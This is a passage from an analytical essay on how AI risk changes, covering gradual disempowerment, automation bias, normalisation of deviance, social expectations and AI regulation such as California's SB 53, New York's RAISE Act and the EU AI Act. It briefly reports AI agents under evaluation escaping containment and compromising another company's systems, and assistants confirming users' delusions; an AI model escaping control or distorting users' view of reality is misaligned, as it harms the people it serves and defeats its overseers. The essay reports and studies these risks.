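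The staff are in a weaker position because their AI systems, though just as loyal, would have little to bargain with once the companies no longer needed the staff's work. Aligning each system with its user protects people only if they have something to offer or a right that others will enforce. Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion, and want AI that answers to individuals to be spread widely enough that everyone has a stake in the economy. Alignment would still prevent other disasters, and without it AI might not benefit anyone.

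If gradual disempowerment happens as described, it passes all three tests for a difference in kind. Its route is new because it starts with systems that work. Elections, markets and public opinion usually correct an institution that neglects people, but here they would be losing their power to do so. Making each system more reliable would not be a remedy, because it would only make the system a better substitute for a person. The result of the correction test would be less clear in the early stages, because people would still have most of their present influence.

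The likelihood of all this is a matter of judgment. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud, who helped develop the argument, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. Many who accept the argument's logic would put the figure far lower.

### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most thorough sociological objection to both gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's scenario. He argues that both include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that restrains it, so society slides towards disaster while people look on. In reality, he says, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. Fear of advanced AI may redirect its development before it arrives, a possibility he calls a "social singularity".

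Leaving out resistance could matter a great deal. Suppose people have lost 1% of their influence, and the loss grows by 30% a year. It passes 50% after 15 years. If resistance cuts the growth to 10% a year, the loss is only about 4% after 15 years and takes 41 years to reach half. If resistance makes the loss shrink, it never reaches half. These figures are invented, but someone who ignores resistance could easily mistake a danger people will contain for one they can't.

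History supports Jedlička's claim at least that workers resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may reduce the harm there, and China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely.

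History is less encouraging about whether resistance succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because the pressure on each system spreads to the others and AI gives states more influence over what people think.

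Hollywood's writers won limits on AI by striking because the studios could not yet do without them. This suggests that such resistance gets weaker as employers and governments need people less. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the first years of the scenario. Whether it still holds later depends on whether people secure durable protections during those years.

Gradual disempowerment reached general news in October 2026, when CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, which quoted a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem". Judging by the headline, most of the audience was new to the idea.

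### Power without work

A lawyer might object that people do not hold their rights in exchange for labour. Few pensioners work, for example, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them because they vote in large numbers and the law entitles them to their pensions. Shareholders likewise control companies in which they have never worked. If citizens kept their votes and owned enough shares, they could all live comfortably without working.

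The example shows that an unproductive group can keep a great deal of power for a long time. But the state depends on workers, who are the pensioners' children and expect to draw pensions themselves. Nobody has seen what happens to such entitlements when the whole population is retired. Drago and Laine advise worrying about the long-run stability of any arrangement in which you have no power. Still, the objection weakens the claim that formal rights must fade once labour loses its value. It also suggests spreading ownership of AI widely before that happens. Norway did something similar with oil through its state fund, which is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen.

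Others object that machines have displaced workers for more than two centuries and left most people in industrial countries far richer and freer. Kulveit and colleagues accept this record, but their explanation is that earlier machines still needed people to run them, so economic growth continued to depend on human participation. In Drago and Laine's example, a laptop made an analyst more productive but could not take an instruction in plain English and do the analyst's job.

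The historical record also looks less reassuring if it includes early farming societies. Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became rigid hierarchies, unlike the foraging societies before them. Agriculture fed far more people, but most of them had little freedom for thousands of years. Industrialisation then favoured states that educated their people and let them trade and experiment. On this account, industrialisation turned out well for people because of what industry required, and we cannot assume that the next transition will require the same things.

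AI could also increase people's influence. A citizen with a good AI adviser could understand a 900-page bill, contest an unfair tax assessment or find neighbours with the same complaint. Drago and Laine want to use AI to strengthen democratic institutions in this way. But companies and ministries would have advisers too, probably better ones. If an AI tool makes citizens twice as effective at lobbying and companies ten times as effective, citizens lose influence even though they lobby better than before. A tool that everyone can afford might still favour citizens where the number of supporters matters more than money, as in an election.

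### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

If institutions were starting to need people less, workers might receive a smaller share of income. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of output in the non-farm business sector at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. However, the share has been falling since about 2000, long before companies had AI systems good enough to replace workers. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of a few dominant companies, among other causes. The low share is equally consistent with the first stage of disempowerment and with AI having had no effect yet.

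Hiring gives a more specific test, because Drago and Laine predicted in April 2025 that companies would cut entry-level recruitment first. That August, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a study of American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The Bank of Korea's figures show the same pattern, with losses among the young and gains among people in their fifties.

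A large Danish study, however, found no significant effect on pay or hours two years after chatbots became widely available, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. The Danish and American findings could both be true, because the Danish study covers an earlier period and mostly follows people who already had jobs, so it could miss the harm to job seekers when companies stop recruiting. Higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 may also explain part of the American decline. At present, the evidence for an effect on young people's hiring is suggestive, and the evidence for a general loss of work is weak.

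None of these figures measures people's influence over institutions. A fall in young people's employment is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that governments or companies have become less responsive to them. Wages could also stay high while officials and managers handed their decisions to AI.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the delegation of decisions. It examines 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and the AI assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort users' view of reality or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had the potential for severe harm of this type. Such conversations were more common when the topic was relationships or lifestyle, and they became more frequent over time. The study's definition of disempowerment does not include simply relying on an assistant, such as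 by accepting good advice on a tax form.

The study also suggests how such individual cases could lead to the larger scenario. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If the people in those teams mostly approve what the AI proposes, and the teams outperform everyone else, work that humans appear to direct may gradually stop reflecting human values. Employee counts would not reveal this change, because the people would still be employed.

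But private conversations reveal little about institutions. A benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers can't stop relying on AI as easily as a worried user can close the chat and ask a friend. To detect the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear, researchers would need to know how often staff overrule an AI system's decisions and whether the office could function for a month without it. Few organisations publish this information.

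## Social expectations of AI and how they alter risk

Whether an office could still function without its AI system depends partly on what the people there have come to expect. An expectation can be a prediction, as when a nurse expects dosing software to be right, or a demand, as when a hospital expects its nurses to use that software. Both kinds can change the risk even when the software stays the same.

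Suppose a hospital's software recommends the wrong dose once in every 1,000 prescriptions. A nurse who expects mistakes will check each dose and catch most of the errors. After seeing several thousand correct doses, she may stop checking. If the hospital then decides that nurses should look after twice as many patients, she will have no time to start checking again. The software's error rate has not changed, but far more of its errors now reach patients.

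### Reliance

People often have good reason to stop checking an AI system's work. Suppose a check costs an office $5 in staff time, and an error that slips through costs it $1,000. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, each check saves the office an average of $20 in losses. If the system is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, a check saves $2, which is less than it costs. But suppose each error also costs a customer $10,000. Even at the lower error rate, a check then prevents an average of $20 in harm to customers, so it is worth making overall, even though the office loses money on it. People are therefore most likely to rely too much on AI when those who could check its work do not bear the harm from its errors.

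When its staff stop checking, the office also loses its only way of knowing the error rate. If an update raises the rate from 0.2% back to 2%, nobody there will notice until customers complain.

People also rely on AI when a little thought would serve them better. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people attempted reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Some could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to give wrong answers on certain puzzles. In the first experiment, compared with people working alone, those with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

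Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them, chosen at random, received only correct recommendations and scored 84.9%. The others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. The trial was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients. On the other hand, people have far more reason to suspect an adviser that is wrong half the time than one that is wrong once in 1,000 cases.

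Long reliance on AI may also weaken the skills people need to check its work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The comparison was observational, so something else may have changed, such as the doctors' workload. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need when reviewing code written by AI.

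This is a problem for any safeguard that depends on human oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. They want developers to design agents that help overseers exercise judgment, and employers to make sure staff keep practising their skills. Their position paper reports no experiment, but the Polish and programming results also suggest that this weakening occurs. If they are right, hiring more reviewers will achieve less than it used to, because each reviewer will catch fewer errors.

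### Obligation

A prediction that AI will do a job well can turn into a demand that people use it. Once most offices answer within a day, customers consider a three-day wait poor service. A professional who ignores a tool that outperforms her may seem negligent, first to her colleagues and eventually to a court.

Such demands can make a check worthless even if nobody abolishes it. Suppose an AI system drafts decisions on benefit claims, and a caseworker needs 20 minutes to check each draft properly, so she can check 24 in an eight-hour day. Her manager sees that the drafts are nearly always fine and sets a target of 48, which leaves 10 minutes for each. She starts to skim. The office can still truthfully report that a person reviews every decision, and its staff numbers have not changed.

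*AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (Majors, 2026) describes pressure of this kind among software engineers. A conference speaker described using AI to clear backlogs and finish a year's worth of rewriting in a few weeks. Managers in the audience looked forward to showing the recording to engineers who refused to release code they had not read. But the speaker's colleagues told Majors that the projects had been a horror show and that some teams were still cleaning up months later. This is only an anecdote, but the managers raised their demands after hearing only the speaker's account.

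In *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, Allspaw (2026) fits such cases into a pattern that the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker identified in earlier technologies. When a new tool is introduced, others expect more of the people who use it. The tool also creates complications, which its users handle with workarounds. These hide the complications, so everything appears from a distance to be running smoothly. Eventually something happens that the workarounds cannot handle, and people looking back call it human error. Anyone extrapolating from incident reports would then see another case of employee carelessness and miss the increased demands on employees.

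An obligation to use AI can also save lives. Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that by June 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis had travelled more than 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. If people came to think it irresponsible to drive themselves where such a taxi was available, fewer people would get hurt. The danger comes when people demand that AI be used before it is reliable enough, or when their demands displace checks that still catch errors.

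### Rebuilding work around AI

Skorburg, a philosopher, does not worry about a sudden AI takeover, because he thinks AI systems are not reliable enough to carry one out. If its errors are independent, a system that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will succeed at least once in four attempts 99.8% of the time, but will succeed in all four only 41% of the time. On a test of real tax work that he cites, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt and 29% of the time on five attempts in a row, almost exactly what independent errors would produce (0.78⁵ ≈ 0.29). If the models failed only on unusual tax returns, an accountant could check those and trust the rest, but if errors fall at random, the accountant has to check every return.

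People's low expectations of AI are a safeguard while they last. Skorburg cites a study by Pan and colleagues, who interviewed and surveyed more than a hundred people building AI agents. Among the deployed agents they could measure, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and three-quarters of the teams relied mainly on people to check the work. Agents have improved a great deal since the study, which dates from the end of 2025, so users may already be giving them more freedom.

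Skorburg worries about how people will make AI reliable. Waymo began in Phoenix suburbs that had new roads laid out on a grid and predictable sunshine. An office can similarly make its work easier for AI by standardising its forms, making its records machine-readable and ending informal exceptions. Its AI system will then make fewer mistakes, but people may find the office hard to run without it. Skorburg thinks the most plausible source of existential risk from AI is handovers that cannot easily be reversed.

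The system doesn't have to be excellent for this to happen. In *The AI Bargain*, Graeff (2026) expects AI to be "just good enough that we won't give it up". Jedlička also points out that technologies often become locked in through sunk costs and routine, not because they are the best available. Britain settled a dispute over railway gauges by law in 1846, and each new line after that made the choice harder to revisit.

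Some companies, however, have returned work from AI to people. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Ford handed quality checks to automated systems and let go of the veteran engineers who had done them. In June 2026, Ford put 350 experienced engineers back on quality. Charles Poon, a vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Illingworth also reports that 32% of US managers have rehired for a role they had cut because of AI.

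These reversals are good evidence that companies can take work back from AI in the first few years. But Ford could do this because engineers with the right experience were still available, including some of its former employees. A company that waits 20 years may find nobody left who has done the job without AI.

### Normalisation of deviance

Organisations can also become used to danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until managers treated it as normal. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then they had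 to prove that the launch was unsafe, although managers should have been responsible for showing that it was safe.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38%. The record therefore showed that disaster was not very likely on any one flight, but not that the risk was acceptable.

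In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that companies building AI are drifting in the same way. They identify four causes. Pressure to deliver makes caution look like an obstacle, and past success makes it look unnecessary. The division of labour keeps warnings from people with the authority to act on them. At Three Mile Island, for example, nuclear plant operators had learned to handle small anomalies without reporting them. Finally, regulators lose their independence. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator's officials overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

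This can happen without anyone acting maliciously or breaking a rule. Barkett and colleagues say AI companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as proof of safety, even though each new model is a different system. The companies also write and enforce most of the policies meant to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident as a sign that the concern is no longer hypothetical. In that incident, AI agents undergoing evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's systems.

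All three historical cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often such drift does, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it examined, including healthcare and rail. But if drift is that common, most of it presumably does not end in catastrophe. AI companies can also still resist drift, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

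If AI companies do fail in this way, they will fail in a familiar way. That counts against a difference in kind, since investigators know a great deal about how organisations drift, even though few of their records concern AI. The remedies are familiar too: Barkett and colleagues recommend safety staff who can stop a release and don't report to the managers who want to ship it, and independent investigators like those who study air crashes. They doubt that more rules would be enough, because organisations can drift while following every rule they have.

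### Moral change

Normalisation changes what an organisation tolerates, but a technology can also change what a whole society considers right. In the mid-twentieth century, mechanical ventilators began to keep people breathing after their brains had permanently stopped working. Doctors had to decide whether such patients were alive, and many countries came to accept brain death as death.

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) sorts the ways technology changes morality into three areas. Technology affects decisions by adding options, as ventilators did, or by making some options easier to choose. It affects relationships by making new ones possible and changing the power and duties within existing ones. It affects perception by giving people new information and new metaphors for understanding a situation.

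A person with an endlessly patient AI companion might come to find ordinary friends demanding, or feel less of a duty to visit a lonely relative. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which young children formed strong bonds within days with warm, touchable robots that could not speak. The experiment does not show whether such bonds last or replace human ones.

Future risk is hard to estimate because the moral standards people use to judge harm may change. If parents came to think it normal for AI to choose their children's schools and friends, parents surveyed about AI's harms would not report this as a loss. Some moral changes are improvements, such as the acceptance of brain death, which made many organ transplants possible. Calling a change harmful therefore requires a reason beyond people today disliking it, such as that it rests on a false belief or that people later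 regret it.

*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence of regret. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when the study appeared in January 2026. The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and had AI models rate each for its potential to disempower the user, on a four-level scale from none to severe. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example when the assistant confirmed a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day.

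Milder cases were much more common. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Many of these users asked whether they were in the wrong, or requested a message they could send to a partner word for word. In 0.018% of all conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, and some who had sent AI-written messages said "it wasn't me". The true figure may be higher, because people rarely return to a chat to report a regret.

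The ratings are approximate. In more than 95% of test cases the AI's rating was within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. The rise over time appeared in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to give feedback on, and the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. Developers often train assistants on such ratings, so if the public expects verdicts from AI, future assistants may be more willing to give them. The researchers acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer. In either case, people's expectations can change the next version of the system as well as how they use this one.

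### Expectations that act before the technology does

Expectations about AI can also have effects before the AI exists. The sociologist Robert Merton's classic example of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a bank run. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prophecy can instead defeat itself, as when a flood warning leads a town to build a wall that keeps the water out.

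Governments act on predictions of this kind. Scholars use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of a desirable future that institutions adopt and promote. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach think such visions make it hard for governments to change course, because investments then have to earn returns and politicians have to keep their promises. As with autonomous weapons, governments can all go ahead because each believes its rivals will.

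Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the idea to people who warn of human extinction, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and critics of AI's current harms. They argue that all three groups portray AI's course as predetermined and so narrow the choice of policies. Their evidence is one text from each group, and it does not fit the claim very well, because two of the texts assume that people can change AI's course. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, the text warning of extinction calls for an international halt, and the critics' text holds that people can reshape AI or reject it.

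A prediction can have such effects even if it is false. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence, but still thinks pursuing it is dangerous.

The extreme case is Jedlička's "social singularity", in which the anticipation of advanced AI redirects its course. He contrasts it with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses people and transforms society. He argues that society could be transformed before that point, because people might act as if it were already near. Protest or delay alone would not count as a social singularity. A social singularity might stop advanced AI from arriving, but it might also lead to repression or a violent conflict between people who depend on AI and people who have lost their livelihoods to it. Jedlička does not say how much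 redirection is enough, so it would be hard to tell when a social singularity had begun.

Events in September 2026 looked like a possible start. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts how the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI's development.

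Observers who doubted the danger still expected the alarm to have consequences. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, thought it might strengthen a public movement against the technology companies. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, thought it might help the leading companies get regulations that only they could afford to meet. But so far the alarm has hardly changed the course of AI development, and OpenAI had released a new leading model by November.

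Exaggerated warnings may make people less cautious and leave them less protected. Alarm in 2023 brought more than 30,000 signatures for a pause in AI development, then faded as people began using AI for work, school and birthday parties, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, blames some of the reaction on sensational warnings that went beyond the evidence. He thinks they made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

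### Students, voters and AI leaders in 2026

Students are already acting on the prediction that AI will take computing jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026). Over two years, enrolment in the field has fallen by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes.

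This could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Students who started in 2026 would mostly graduate around 2030. If too few people can then review AI-written code, companies will have to trust AI with more of it, and there will be fewer jobs for programmers, as the students predicted. A shortage could instead raise programmers' pay and attract students back. The figures do not show how much of the fall comes from expectations. Entry-level jobs were already disappearing, and graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, whose numbers also vary with visa policy.

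On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents mostly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes are evidence of resistance to AI's present effects more than of fear of its future. The votes may protect the towns concerned, but they will reduce the risks of advanced AI only if developers build less overall, or more slowly, rather than building elsewhere.

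A dispute later that month concerned what people should let AI do. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

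The companies are rivals, so each had a commercial reason to appear on humanity's side. Still, their leaders now say publicly that people should stay in control, and this may help. Customers, employees and legislators can hold them to it, and a company that later wanted to hand control to AI would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is less clear for a benefits office, which could let AI sort claims one year, draft decisions the next and approve the simple ones the year after. Each step is a task, but together they determine who receives public money. Requiring people to make these decisions would protect claimants only if caseworkers had the time and skill to disagree with the AI.

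## Regulation as a cause of change in AI risk

A government that wants caseworkers to be able to overrule AI has to decide when to make that a requirement. If it acts before benefits offices adopt AI, it must guess which decisions will need a person. If it waits to see the effects, the offices may have already rebuilt their staffing and records around the software, and changing course will be expensive. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early on, before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, it is entrenched.

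Whenever the government passes a new law, companies will adapt to it, and the risk will change again. Data from before the law come from companies that had no reason to avoid it. Any risk estimate therefore depends partly on the law in force, and changing that law can move a risk elsewhere as well as reduce it.

### Law that arrives late

Regulators have erred both by restricting too much and by doing too little. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and that governments are still struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction.

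Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the lag of law behind technology into the time governments take to notice a change, to respond to it, and to help the people it has harmed. Liu's example is a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while workers continue picking and packing. Employment statistics show the same jobs, although the work has changed. Liu concedes that robots run by general-purpose AI are mostly still in research, pilots or early sales, so the argument is a forecast.

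The European Union's AI Act shows how slowly regulators can respond to AI. The EU adopted it in 2024, but after amendments in 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. By then, many companies will be using AI that did not exist when the Act was drafted.

Matthijs Maas, whose book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) Chesterman reviews, proposes that regulators start from sociotechnical change, meaning the ways a technology changes what people and institutions do, rather than from the technology itself. Some old laws show why this matters. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and many countries make it an offence to leave a car unattended. The drafters could assume that a person would be present, which is no longer true of autonomous ships and cars.

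A rule about the technology might cover every AI system above a certain size that a benefits office used. A rule about sociotechnical change might instead apply once the office sent out decisions that no staff member had time to check, whatever software it used. The second rule would address the harm more directly, but someone would first have to notice that staff had stopped checking, and official statistics don't record that.

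Chesterman thinks the approach could help regulators direct their limited attention, but objects that Maas does not explain who would act on it. Maas writes "we" more than 400 times, even though the states and companies with power over AI have different incentives. Chesterman adds that major changes to global institutions require a crisis, as the creation of the United Nations required the Second World War, though he accepts that the Montreal Protocol was reached quickly. If he is right about crises, international law is least suited to a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again.

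### Marginal risk

Legislators also have to decide which risks count. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic AI risks, then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Suppose a would-be poisoner has a 2% chance of success with a search engine and a 3% chance with an AI model. The marginal risk is one percentage point, which is the most that restricting the model could remove.

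This standard works well if only the tool changes, but it can mislead if the tool also changes its surroundings. A regulator who compared the imaginary insurer's earlier and later AI systems decision by decision would find a negative marginal risk and miss the harm from removing the reviewers. Comparing the whole company before and after the change would avoid this mistake, but the regulator would need data that few companies collect.

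The baseline for measuring risk also matters. If regulators accepted any model that was no more than 10% riskier than the last, risk could more than double in eight generations without a single model failing the test. California and New York have guarded against this in one respect. Their laws exclude the risk from information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that the laws regulate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry at once.

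Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers use simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons rather than wait for harm. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. This fairly answers the charge that they rely only on past accidents. But physicists can predict the explosion from a well-tested theory, and nobody has such a theory of how institutions will behave once they stop needing people.

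### Lists of dangers

Legislators can also build extrapolation into a law by listing the dangers it covers. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk in the same terms as New York's, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). A model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The incident must also take one of three forms:

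- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The accumulated harms Kasirzadeh describes would mostly fall outside this definition because they build up over many incidents, and gradual disempowerment need not involve any incident. The flash crash of 2010 fits none of the three forms. Even if it did, the bill amending New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

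The EU's AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk. It bans some, such as social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, in fields such as hiring, education and policing, must arrange human oversight, keep technical documentation and pass an assessment before selling them. Some lower-risk uses carry only transparency duties, and the rest face no special rules. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of such schemes to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers wanted to lighten the burden on industry and focus officials' time where it mattered most. Fry objects that the probability or size of some harms from AI is too uncertain to calculate, so a regulator cannot rank them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that even for calculable risks, no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

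Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues more broadly that risk-based rules assume linear harm, in which causes are stable and a given amount of control removes a predictable amount of risk. But companies respond to the rules. They may split a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless, or pass the risky step to a customer. A system that is low-risk on its own may also become dangerous as one step in a longer process. Compliance can then rise while the harm moves to places that regulators don't watch.

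Suppose AI causes 100 units of harm a year, 60 of them in a field that a government decides to regulate. The rules halve the harm in that field, to 30 units, but 20 units reappear in fields without rules. The regulator records a 50% improvement, but total harm falls by only 10%, to 90 units. If 40 units reappeared instead, total harm would rise to 110.

Paz describes how displacement could happen but does not measure a case of it, so the number of units that reappear is unknown. He also claims that no refinement could make risk-based regulation work for complex systems. This claim is too strong, because his own remedies, such as monitoring and revising rules, are compatible with risk-based regulation. The EU already requires companies to report serious incidents after a high-risk system goes on sale, and to have the system reassessed if it changes substantially.

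The main defence of such rules is that legislators need evidence before they impose costs, and companies need to know what to do. A judge could not enforce a duty to "prevent disempowerment". Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour laws that produce evidence, through disclosure, outside testing and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

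But companies can disclose only what they look for. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve safety policies between 8% and 34%, and most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. California requires large developers to publish and follow such policies, but a company could fully comply and still overlook dangers that its policy doesn't name.

### Thresholds for computing power

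Several laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Legislators measure this in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic operations a computer does. Computing power is a rough proxy for a model's abilities, but developers can count it before anyone has used the model.

| Law | Training threshold | Further condition for the heaviest duties | Status |
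|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs | None | In force |
| California | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs | Annual revenue above $500 million | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs | Annual revenue above $500 million | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs poses "systemic risk", and the model's developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, so a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

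The wording of these laws leaves gaps. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them, so an insurer that dismissed its reviewers would have no duties under it. A well-funded company could also spend billions on a model and escape the heaviest duties because it had little revenue. New York's original text would have covered some of these companies because it counted spending on computing, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state replaced this test with California's revenue test.

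Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, creates another gap. JD Supra reported that New York's original text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, whereas California's did not. New York's final definitions have no such clause. Both states count the computing a developer uses to refine an existing model, so a developer can't avoid the threshold just by dividing the training into stages.

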